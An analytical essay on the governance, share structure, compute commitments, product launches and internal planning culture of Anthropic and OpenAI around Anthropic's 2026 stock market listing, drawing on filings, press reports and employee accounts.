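Anthropic has five classes of shares, some of which exist only to give their holders votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of them, and the prospectus covers the rest.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
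| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the board. The Trust is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the filing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman.

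Anthropic's founders hold the only Class F share through a company of their own. The share gives them 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors, and issuing more shares does not dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their company for 90 days. The public can therefore buy a large part of Anthropic's future profits and still be outvoted on these matters whenever most of the founders agree.

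These powers provide less independent oversight than the phrase "elects a majority of the board" suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a model they considered unsafe that Thursday, they could not cancel the release. They would have three days to advise the directors and, if the directors would not listen, replace the ones they had elected and hope that the new majority gave the chief executive different instructions.

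The Trust also did not fully use its power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-seat board on which the Trust could fill four seats but had left one vacant. The six directors were three chosen by the Trust, one elected by investors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he, his sister and the investors' director could have won a vote against the Trust's three directors.

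Others may be able to override the Trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. loops did not find it in the company's certificate of incorporation and supposed it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz concludes that, under the structure for the listed company, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks good for corporate governance in general, but not designed for AI safety.

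The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had chosen both. Anthropic, however, put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the independent Trust controls most of the board, so Amodei could join a committee that would otherwise have had no founders.

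These arrangements are unusually well documented. Anthropic has rules for what happens if its founders deadlock or leave, and for the board that would follow them, whose directors would serve staggered three-year terms. Most startups have no such rules, and neither do quite a few established companies. Nobody knows yet whether the people involved would follow the rules in a serious dispute.

### The week OpenAI's board lost

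OpenAI has had a dispute over who controls it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit's board remained in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and on paper they could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* how employees revolted and investors put huge pressure on the company. Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later described a breakdown in trust.

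OpenAI's board lost even though the written rules were on its side. Nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and without them the directors would have controlled a company with very little in it. Employees have less leverage at a firm whose value is in factories, patents or long contracts. In that week OpenAI behaved like a startup, where authority belongs to whoever the staff will follow. Such a revolt may be harder to repeat with 4,500 employees, who are less likely to act together than the roughly 770 who worked there then. But the board had the formal power to remove the chief executive, and his removal lasted only four days, so the formal powers of Anthropic's Trust may also give it less control than they appear to.

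OpenAI has since rebuilt its controls. In May 2024, the board formed a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left it that September, when it became independent under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. This power is more direct than that of Anthropic's Trust, since the committee can act on a release without first replacing directors.

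In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, on terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The safety committee stayed with the Foundation and can still halt a release.

These terms may not be final. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change them. OpenAI has already had three legal arrangements in ten years, and Anthropic was still rewriting its certificate of incorporation in the autumn before its listing. Companies of their size have usually settled who controls them long ago, but the labs have been working that out while also working out what to sell.

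### Does founder control make a company a startup?

Founders or families hold voting control at many old companies, not just young ones. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and still holds about 60% of the votes at its parent company, Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The New York Times dates from 1851, and a special class of shares lets the family that bought it in 1896 elect most of its directors.

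Shares that give insiders extra votes have also become more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Such shares are therefore better evidence of when a company went public, and in which industry, than of how established it is.

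Anthropic's founders also acquired their special votes late. In a typical startup, the founders own nearly everything at first and lose control as they sell shares to investors. Anthropic's seven founders now own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 10% of the company between them. When the company began preparing the new Class F shares, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that its leaders had never had extra voting power before. Anthropic added these shares because it was about to become a public company.

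Founder control is indirectly relevant to whether a lab behaves like a startup. Public shareholders tend to dislike surprises, and in most companies they can press managers to choose a business and stick to it. They cannot do this at Anthropic, so the founders can keep changing the product for as long as the money lasts. They can also delay a profitable model because it is dangerous. The share structure does not by itself make either more likely.

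### Ordering computers for an unknown product

The largest figures in Anthropic's filings are its purchase commitments and leases, which total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), and Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

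These sums are like the obligations of a heavy industrial firm, and they only make sense if Anthropic keeps growing as quickly as a startup. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first year. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion, spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, is about $100 billion a year. If compute continued to take 55% of revenue, as it did in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need average revenue of around $190 billion a year to support that spending. If it grew at 25% a year, like a mature technology giant, it would not reach that level until 2031.

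Anthropic has a good reason to sign long contracts, because renting compute at short notice costs more. Short-term compute cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter and was one of the two main causes it gave for its operating loss (the other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity). We can also infer less about future products from the commitments than their size suggests. An airline orders aircraft years before it sets its routes, because it is confident that people will want to fly somewhere. Anthropic is similarly betting that customers will want a great deal of AI in 2030, in whatever form. Organisation theory led us to expect this combination of long-term plans for data centres and short-term plans for products.

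Fried notes that Anthropic must make minimum payments for compute whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers pay for what they use and sign no multiyear contracts. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because someone can always overtake everyone else with something new. He can switch to another model if that happens, but Anthropic can't easily get out of its compute commitments.

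Customers have some reason to cut back, too. In the same Axios article, an AI consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. Matt Rogers, the head of the household technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" for the labs.

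Anthropic has room for error. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, not counting money from the listing. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and compute cost $100 billion a year, that would cover the difference for about four and a half years, or less after salaries and other costs.

Nearly a quarter of the total, about $213.8 billion, is also less firmly committed, because the contracts can be terminated or depend on conditions not yet met. For example, Anthropic's deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX, which is run by the owner of a rival AI lab, withdraw the capacity when Anthropic might need it most.

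## The product record: launches, withdrawals and changes of strategy

Anthropic has ordered roughly two decades of computing capacity, but Claude Code, the product behind much of its recent growth, is less than two years old. Claude Code is an agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task with little supervision. Three other products in this table are also agents. The table covers the two companies' best-known launches since late 2022.

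| Product | What it does | Launch | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chatbot | November 2022, as a preview | Still on sale |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Chatbot, and model access for developers | March 2023 | Still on sale |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Video generator | December 2024; new version and app in September 2025 | OpenAI retired the first version in the US on 13 March 2026 and announced the end of the app on 24 March |
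| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Coding agent | February 2025, as a preview | Still on sale |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Coding agent | May 2025, as a preview | Still on sale |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Agent for office work | January 2026, as a preview | Anthropic began merging it with the Claude chatbot in September 2026 |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Personal agents that can browse, send email and shop | September 2026, for higher-priced plans | OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026 |

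The dates for Claude Code and Cowork come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). The dates for Dots come from Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI sunsets Sora app after 6 months of scrutiny* (2026) gives the date OpenAI retired the first Sora, and AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) covers Sora's closure.

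Four of the seven products began as previews, which companies tend to use when they are unsure what customers will do with a product. Otherwise, the table is only a rough guide to how certain the companies were about their products. It doesn't show when planning began, so a product that surprised the public may have been on an internal schedule for two years. A product can also change a lot while keeping its name. ChatGPT has the longest unbroken run in the table, but the 2022 version could only exchange text. The table also makes both companies look more erratic than a full catalogue would, because it lists the best-known products, which are mostly big successes and conspicuous failures.

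### How the main source of revenue moved

OpenAI first earned money by charging other companies for the amount of text their software sent to its GPT-3 model. Altman told Stratechery that copywriting was the only category in which people built a real business on GPT-3. But developers kept chatting with the model on a test page. OpenAI had thought about a chatbot before it sold access to GPT-3, but had held back because the model was not good enough.

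OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and planned to launch a chatbot with it. Altman thought that releasing a much better model and a chat format together might be too much of a shock, so he pushed to release the chatbot first, with the weaker GPT-3.5. Staff chose the name ChatGPT a day or so before the launch, and many of them expected a flop. OpenAI had planned the product but badly underestimated the demand. Altman says that within six months OpenAI went "from basically not a company to a whole big company".

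Consumer subscriptions then became OpenAI's main business, but by the third quarter of 2026 business customers brought in just as much.

Anthropic concentrated on businesses much earlier than OpenAI, and Axios largely credits that choice for Anthropic's lead in mid-2026. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp payments data cited by Axios. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses paying by usage brought in about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The other $3.2 billion or so came from individual subscriptions and all other sources.

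Anthropic's customers stayed much the same, but what they bought changed. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, nine months after the preview, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. An analyst at Morningstar called it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%.

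Claude Code's February figure works out at about $210 million a month, roughly an eighth of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026. That share understates how much Anthropic depends on programmers, because other firms pay for access to Claude to build their own coding tools. Even an eighth is a lot for a product that had not existed 13 months earlier, and it is a sign of how uncertain it was which products would bring in revenue.

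Cowork may or may not repeat this success. Anthropic reports that customers adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But according to Rijo, business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month each on average.

### Why plans follow the models

A lab starts training a model months before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do. Product teams can guess, but they learn which ideas have become practical only when they can try the finished model or something close to it. OpenAI, for example, took years to develop a model good enough for its chatbot.

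New models can also make work worthless. Suppose Tern, the invented translation firm, spends four months building a tool to catch the wrong dates its AI model puts into contracts. Nobody will need the tool if the next model gets dates right, but if Tern waits and the next model still gets them wrong, Tern has lost four months. Often it makes sense to build something crude and reassess after the next release, so Tern ends up planning from one model to the next.

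Tern buys its models from another company, but a lab that builds its own has the same problem with its prices. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, Opus 5. A customer with a fixed amount of work would pay about 40% less, and Anthropic would need about 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue. Cheaper and better models attract more work, so Anthropic can reasonably hope for that increase, but it cannot know how much demand will grow when it draws up next year's budget.

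Rivals add to the uncertainty. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and partly to how impressive they found OpenAI's Astra. To forecast its revenue a year ahead, Anthropic would have to predict how good its next few models will be, as well as OpenAI's and Google's. Customers face uncertainty too, since Anthropic warns that it may retire models on which they have built their own procedures.

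### Sora and other changes of mind

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 to win some of the attention, and perhaps advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI shutting down Sora* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) cites an estimate of 100,000 downloads on the first day, even though users needed an invitation, and says the app reportedly reached a million sooner than ChatGPT had. But by January it had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States.

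In December 2025, while interest in Sora was fading, OpenAI signed a three-year licence to use more than 200 Disney characters in it. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI (Thurrott, *OpenAI is killing its Sora video generator*, 2026). On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end both the Sora app and developers' access to Sora, and the Disney deal collapsed less than four months after it was signed. OpenAI also dropped a plan to put video generation inside ChatGPT (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). Eleven days before the announcement, it had moved American users from the first version of Sora to the second.

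An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company was focusing its efforts as demand for compute grew, and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Sora was competing for chips with OpenAI's other products, including its coding agents. Nothing suggests that a better video model had made it obsolete. So a lab may drop a product that still works because something else it sells has become more valuable.

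Closing a fading app is ordinary and probably good management. The Disney licence is better evidence that OpenAI was unsure about its products, because a company doesn't normally license characters for three years if it expects to leave the video business in the spring. But OpenAI risked less than the length of the contract suggests. The deal involved no cash licence fee, only stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

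OpenAI had changed its priorities only a few months earlier, in a "code red" that paused its advertising and shopping work, but the pause was short. In January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT. Shopping has also returned in a different form, with Dots able to make purchases for their users. The retreat in March went further, ending projects that the code red would only have delayed. Bloomberg describes it as part of an effort to simplify OpenAI's product range.

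In about six months, OpenAI launched a social video app, suspended its advertising plans, resumed them, signed a licence with Disney and left video altogether. It made all these changes within one budget year, so on strategy it still behaves much like a startup. Anthropic has been steadier, selling mostly to businesses and adding Claude Code and Cowork to what it offers them. When it began merging Cowork with the chatbot after eight months, it was changing how it packaged its products more than its strategy.

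### When AI writes the code

Product plans also have to change faster now because engineers need less time to build a product once a new model makes it possible. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the amended prospectus, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. In June, Claude wrote over 80% of new production code, according to Ghosh (2026) in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. If the two measures are comparable, the share of code written by people roughly halved over the summer.

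The average engineer at Anthropic contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic has not launched 45 times as many products. An agent may write ten lines where an experienced programmer would have written one, and the company has to maintain the extra code.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a team that began with an empty folder in late August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the project had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. Lopopolo estimates that it took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

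The agents delivered their code in about 1,500 batches, each adding roughly 670 lines on average. Each engineer handled about 3.5 batches a day and would have had to read more than 2,000 lines daily to check them all. The team made human review optional and gave nearly all of the reviewing to other agents. It still had too few people to test whether the product worked. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they automated the cleanup.

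Faster coding speeds up a launch by less than it speeds up the programming. If a product takes ten weeks to launch, four of them spent on programming, and agents do the programming ten times as fast, the company saves 3.6 weeks and the launch still takes 6.4. Most of that time goes on deciding what to build, testing it, and getting lawyers and customers to agree to it. A manager in a hurry will then try to shorten those steps, which include safety testing.

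One of Lopopolo's findings counts against the theory that changing products keep structures loose. His agents could not learn from conversations or from colleagues' unwritten knowledge, so the engineers had to write down their plans, standards and design decisions, and enforce strict rules about how the parts of the program fit together. He says teams usually put off such rules until they have hundreds of engineers. Here the fastest way of working needed more formal rules, although they governed the software and not who at OpenAI decides what to sell.

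Lopopolo cautions that the product was an internal test version, that other teams probably won't get the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody knows how well code written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

### The plan in Anthropic's filing

Programming is only part of "closing the loop", Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (KSL, September 2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

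Anthropic's spending fits this plan. By Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on developing future ones. For a company with so many paying customers, that is an unusually heavy commitment to what March calls exploration, even if much of the work improves a known kind of model.

The plan leaves open what Anthropic will sell. The prospectus names a broad category, "Virtual Collaborators", for AI systems that do complex work alongside people. The category includes Claude Code and Cowork, and would include most products Anthropic might plausibly launch next.

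If the plan succeeds, product certainty will probably fall further, because better models will arrive sooner. Rijo quotes a warning in the amended filing that Anthropic may "imminently" reach what its safety framework defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning is based on internal estimates and expectations of future models, not on what current models can do. According to Europa Press, Anthropic also says that its measurements lag behind events, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. It does not expect Claude to be able to build new generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering new rules to keep people in charge.

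### Has the business really changed?

There is a good case that the table exaggerates how much has changed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the same business for years. They sell access to a general AI model, for a monthly fee or by usage. OpenAI has charged by usage since 2020 and introduced a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in early 2023. The customers who gained access to Dots in December 2026 were also paying $20. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Pro and gets most of its revenue from usage charges.

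On this view, Codex, Cowork and Dots are new uses for a product that customers already buy. An electricity company in 1930 did not have to foresee television to plan its power stations, and it would be odd to call the company a startup because it didn't. Blank's definition also supports this view, since both labs found customers, prices and sales channels some time ago.

Established firms also withdraw products, sometimes faster than OpenAI did. Microsoft was 35 years old when it launched the Kin phone in 2010, and it dropped the phone in less than two months. A new main product doesn't turn a company back into a startup either. The iPhone grew from nothing to about half of Apple's revenue in roughly five years, but Apple still had the factory schedules, shops and accountants of an established company.

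These comparisons work well for how the labs charge and fairly well for whom Anthropic sells to, but less well for the product itself. Unlike electricity, AI models go out of date and differ between suppliers. Few customers would now pay the original price for a model from 2024, and customers notice within weeks when a rival's model is better. The labs' businesses also change quickly. Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in about a year, and OpenAI abandoned a line of business six months after launching an app for it.

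Customers' contracts offer some evidence of which view buyers take. Large users of electricity often commit to purchases years ahead, but many of Anthropic's customers do not. At the end of June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of signed business that it had not yet delivered. Its sales over the next three months were $17.0 billion, so the signed business amounted to less than two months of sales. Anthropic is now offering businesses lower prices if they accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If many of them agree, it will be able to predict its total sales much better, though not necessarily which products it will sell.

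## What people inside the labs report

Only employees can describe how a lab decides what to build. One of the fullest descriptions comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build Codex. He had earlier co-founded Segment, a customer data company. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* on his blog about three weeks after leaving. TechCrunch's *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it’s really like to work there* reports that he left because he wanted to be a founder again, not because of any "drama".

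### A year at OpenAI

When French-Owen arrived, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and was told "this doesn't exist", according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. A few engineers or researchers would start a project without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. Staff communicated almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat service, and he received about ten emails in his whole time there. He regularly read OpenAI news in the press before the company had announced it to staff.

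Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI decided to launch one. KnowTechie, summarising TechCrunch, adds that several teams built similar tools without knowing about each other, which suggests that much of the overlap was accidental. A team of about 17 people then built and launched Codex in seven weeks. French-Owen, who had a newborn, worked until 11 or midnight most nights and also worked most weekends.

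The code also reflected hurried work by people from very different backgrounds. French-Owen, quoted in Willison (2025), described software built for huge scale by ten-year Google veterans alongside throwaway experiments by new PhD graduates. Nobody enforced a common style across the company, and he called the main back-end program "a bit of a dumping ground".

French-Owen admired OpenAI's ability to change direction "on a dime" at its size, and wrote that it committed fully once it chose a direction. So someone must be able to commit the whole company, as Altman did with his "code red" a few months later. French-Owen's description of decisions made by whoever does the work seems to fit the beginning of a project better than its end.

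He was fairly positive about safety, writing that many people at OpenAI worked on it, more than readers of the company's critics might guess. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection (hidden text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). He saw less work on what he called theoretical risks, such as AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. He did not claim to have audited any of this work.

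### When two thirds of the staff are new

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen joined and over 3,000 a year later, by which time he was in the top 30% by tenure. Growth from 1,000 to 3,000 means that at least two thirds of the staff had been there for less than a year. If nobody had left, someone with exactly a year's service would be in the top 33%, and if 10% of the original staff had left, that person would be in the top 30%. Most people were new because OpenAI had hired so many, and the headcounts, though too rough to give a precise turnover rate, don't suggest that experienced staff were leaving in large numbers.

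At a company growing this fast, most employees were not there for even fairly recent events. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees when its board removed Altman in November 2023, so at most about a quarter of the staff in the summer of 2025 had been there at the time. The rest knew about the most serious dispute in the company's history from colleagues and the news.

Smaller lessons are easier to lose. Suppose an engineer at Tern, the invented translation firm, adds a rule that the software must never translate the names of courts, because a client once sent papers to the wrong one. He explains the rule in a chat thread and later leaves. A year later, a new colleague notices that the rule slows the software down and deletes it. The explanation is still in the archive, but she would only search for it if she suspected it existed. Safety checks are especially vulnerable to this, because a working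 check prevents the accidents that would remind people why they need it.

New recruits also have advantages, as in March's simulation, but the moderate flow of recruits there is very different from tripling the staff. March's recruits could also learn from an official set of beliefs, whereas French-Owen's colleagues had to find much of what they needed to know in Slack.

The problem has probably eased, because OpenAI's growth has slowed. It had 3,000 employees in the summer of 2025 and roughly 4,500 in July 2026, so at least a third had joined within the year, down from two thirds. Long service is still rare, though. Even if everyone from November 2023 had stayed, they would be only about 17% of the current staff. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He called himself "among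 the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

### Ninety-day plans at Anthropic

The best-known description of work at Anthropic is *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, published in early 2026 by Steve Yegge, an outside programmer who spent years at Amazon and Google. He had talked to nearly 40 people there over four months, from co-founders to sales staff. He writes that everyone eventually mentions the chaos, and that he was told Anthropic makes no operating plan for more than 90 days ahead. Employees described a "hive mind" in which anybody can build a prototype, colleagues try it, and the good ones attract more people. Yegge says no central authority makes the decisions.

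Anthropic can't work entirely by having groups of colleagues try out prototypes. It has agreed to buy computing capacity for roughly the next two decades, and it didn't make that decision by prototyping. Yegge partly allows for this, since he expects Anthropic to be more "normal" where it deals with the outside world, for example in sales and in keeping its services running. He also warns that his essay consists of "just hunches".

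Yegge thinks Anthropic's loose structure works because people cooperate when there is more work than they can do, and start fighting over territory when there isn't. He watched this happen at Google after 2011, when Larry Page became chief executive and cut the number of projects but kept all the engineers. If Yegge is right, the structure depends partly on Anthropic's growth, and will be harder to maintain if the company ever hires faster than it finds things to do. Yegge himself calls the arrangement fragile. rlsutter's *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling* goes further and argues that such arrangements reliably break because they ignore the psychology of the people in them.

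An employee told Yegge that Anthropic launched Claude Cowork ten days after first having the idea. But Felix Rieseberg, who helped build Cowork, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* that Anthropic had already been prototyping tools that carry out tasks for non-programmers for at least a year and a half. In December 2025, its staff noticed more and more people using Claude Code for jobs like managing expenses and organising notes. Rieseberg's team then spent most of the ten days putting the best pieces of the old prototypes on top of Claude Code.

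Anthropic had known for some time that it wanted to sell an agent for office work, but it did not know which version to build until it saw how its customers behaved.

Rieseberg says that instead of writing a memo before starting, his colleagues now build all the candidates, test them on a small group and keep the best. This duplication is more deliberate than the kind French-Owen saw at OpenAI. Teams can also be tiny. Three people took Claude Design, a tool for designers, from idea to launch in about ten weeks, according to *Designing with Claude*, a summary of a talk about the product. Job titles are also vague. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* calls Rieseberg a product manager, but his official title is "member of technical staff".

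### The executive hired to bring order

OpenAI has tried to become more orderly. In August 2025 it put Fidji Simo in charge of its products and business operations. She had spent a decade at Meta and then run the grocery delivery company Instacart. The Verge's *The power shift inside OpenAI* described her task as turning "a chaotic, unprofitable startup" into a disciplined public company. She seemed the person most likely to introduce a proper roadmap.

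Four months later, Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that OpenAI "doesn’t follow a typical product roadmap cycle". She explained that research breakthroughs arrive irregularly and can change the company's direction, so its products have to follow. She admitted this could be difficult for somebody who used to love planning. She also wrote that OpenAI started with no plan to build a consumer or business product, and that its staff often debate whether a successful product would distract them from their mission.

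One of Simo's examples was Sora, which began as research into how AI could understand physics. The idea for the app came when staff saw what the second version of the model could do. Less than four months after she wrote this, OpenAI announced that it was ending the app. Simo played an important part in cutting such side projects and concentrating on revenue, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). So she did bring some discipline, but through another sudden change of strategy. In July 2026, less than a year after she started, she gave up her full-time post because of a chronic illness and became an adviser, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role to Prioritize Health* (2026).

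Simo writes that at other companies a separate team often acts as a gatekeeper just before launch, whereas at OpenAI safety is "everyone's job". She presents this as a strength, and engineers who think about misuse while designing a product can avoid problems that a late test would only detect. But an auditor might consider it a weakness, because people who share responsibility for a launch are badly placed to stop it. Hospitals, for example, employ separate staff to count infections even though they want every surgeon to care about them.

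She also defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing new abilities in stages and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson describes the same practice as trial and error, and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. They seem to agree on what OpenAI does but disagree about whether it is still acceptable.

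### Signs of a larger company

Accounts from 2026 are more mixed. In *Six Months @ OpenAI* (2026), an engineer from the startup world who had sworn never to work at a big company thinks OpenAI is one. But the engineer found "very little barrier" to releasing new work, and says executives answer Slack messages the same day. Rank does not always depend on age either. Asirvatham and Mokski mention in *The future of the firm* that they were both 24 when they began managing their own teams at OpenAI.

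By August 2026, OpenAI had a mailbox called "friction", through which employees could tell Altman and Brockman directly what was obstructing their work, according to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI设专有邮箱，员工投诉可直达CEO奥尔特曼* (2026). A company of 40 people would not need one, so the mailbox is a sign that bureaucracy had become noticeable. But the remedy is typical of a startup, because it bypasses managers and relies on the founders' attention. If each of 4,500 employees wrote once a month, the two men would receive more than 200 complaints every working day.

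OpenAI's management has also changed too often for its roles to settle. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had gone through nearly six reorganisations that year by mid-August. Wallstreetcn's summary of the same article says nearly five. Both counts work out to about one every six weeks. Some employees were frustrated, and one insider described executives competing for Altman's attention. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, resigned about eight months after she started. Wallstreetcn adds that several executives moved into new or vaguely defined jobs before they left. OpenAI replied that it works at an exceptional pace and isn't afraid to change its structure.

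This is roughly what organisation theory predicts for a firm whose product keeps changing, but it is odd for a company that was hiring executives to make it more professional. OpenAI seems to have developed the office politics of a large corporation before it had stable roles. Recruiting from large corporations doesn't necessarily help. In a passage quoted by *Calvin’s reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen noticed a "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta and thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days. Some of those engineers may have moved because Meta was no longer like that.

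Employees also still have some power over their leaders. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to report on a dispute that Brockman lost to his own staff. OpenAI's employees can evidently still revolt despite the company's size, although making one executive retreat is much easier than restoring a dismissed chief executive.

### How far to trust the witnesses

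These accounts come from very few people. French-Owen was one of more than 3,000 employees and called his post "my little window into it". He noted that some teams worked at full speed while others kept a steadier pace. Yegge spoke to more people, but only those willing to talk to him, and he reported most of what they said without naming them.

Nearly everyone also had something to gain. Yegge writes that Anthropic's employees expected to become extremely rich if they kept quiet, so those who did talk had a reason to flatter the company. French-Owen hoped to start another company, and few founders in AI want to offend OpenAI. Simo wrote as one of OpenAI's most senior executives. The Financial Times' sources are anonymous, and some may have lost the disputes they described.

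But their interests differ, which makes the points they agree on more credible. French-Owen, Simo and Yegge all describe product planning that covers only a short period or barely exists. Simo's evidence is the most persuasive because she was hired to impose order, and announcing a roadmap would have made her look good. The claim that nobody is in charge has much less support.

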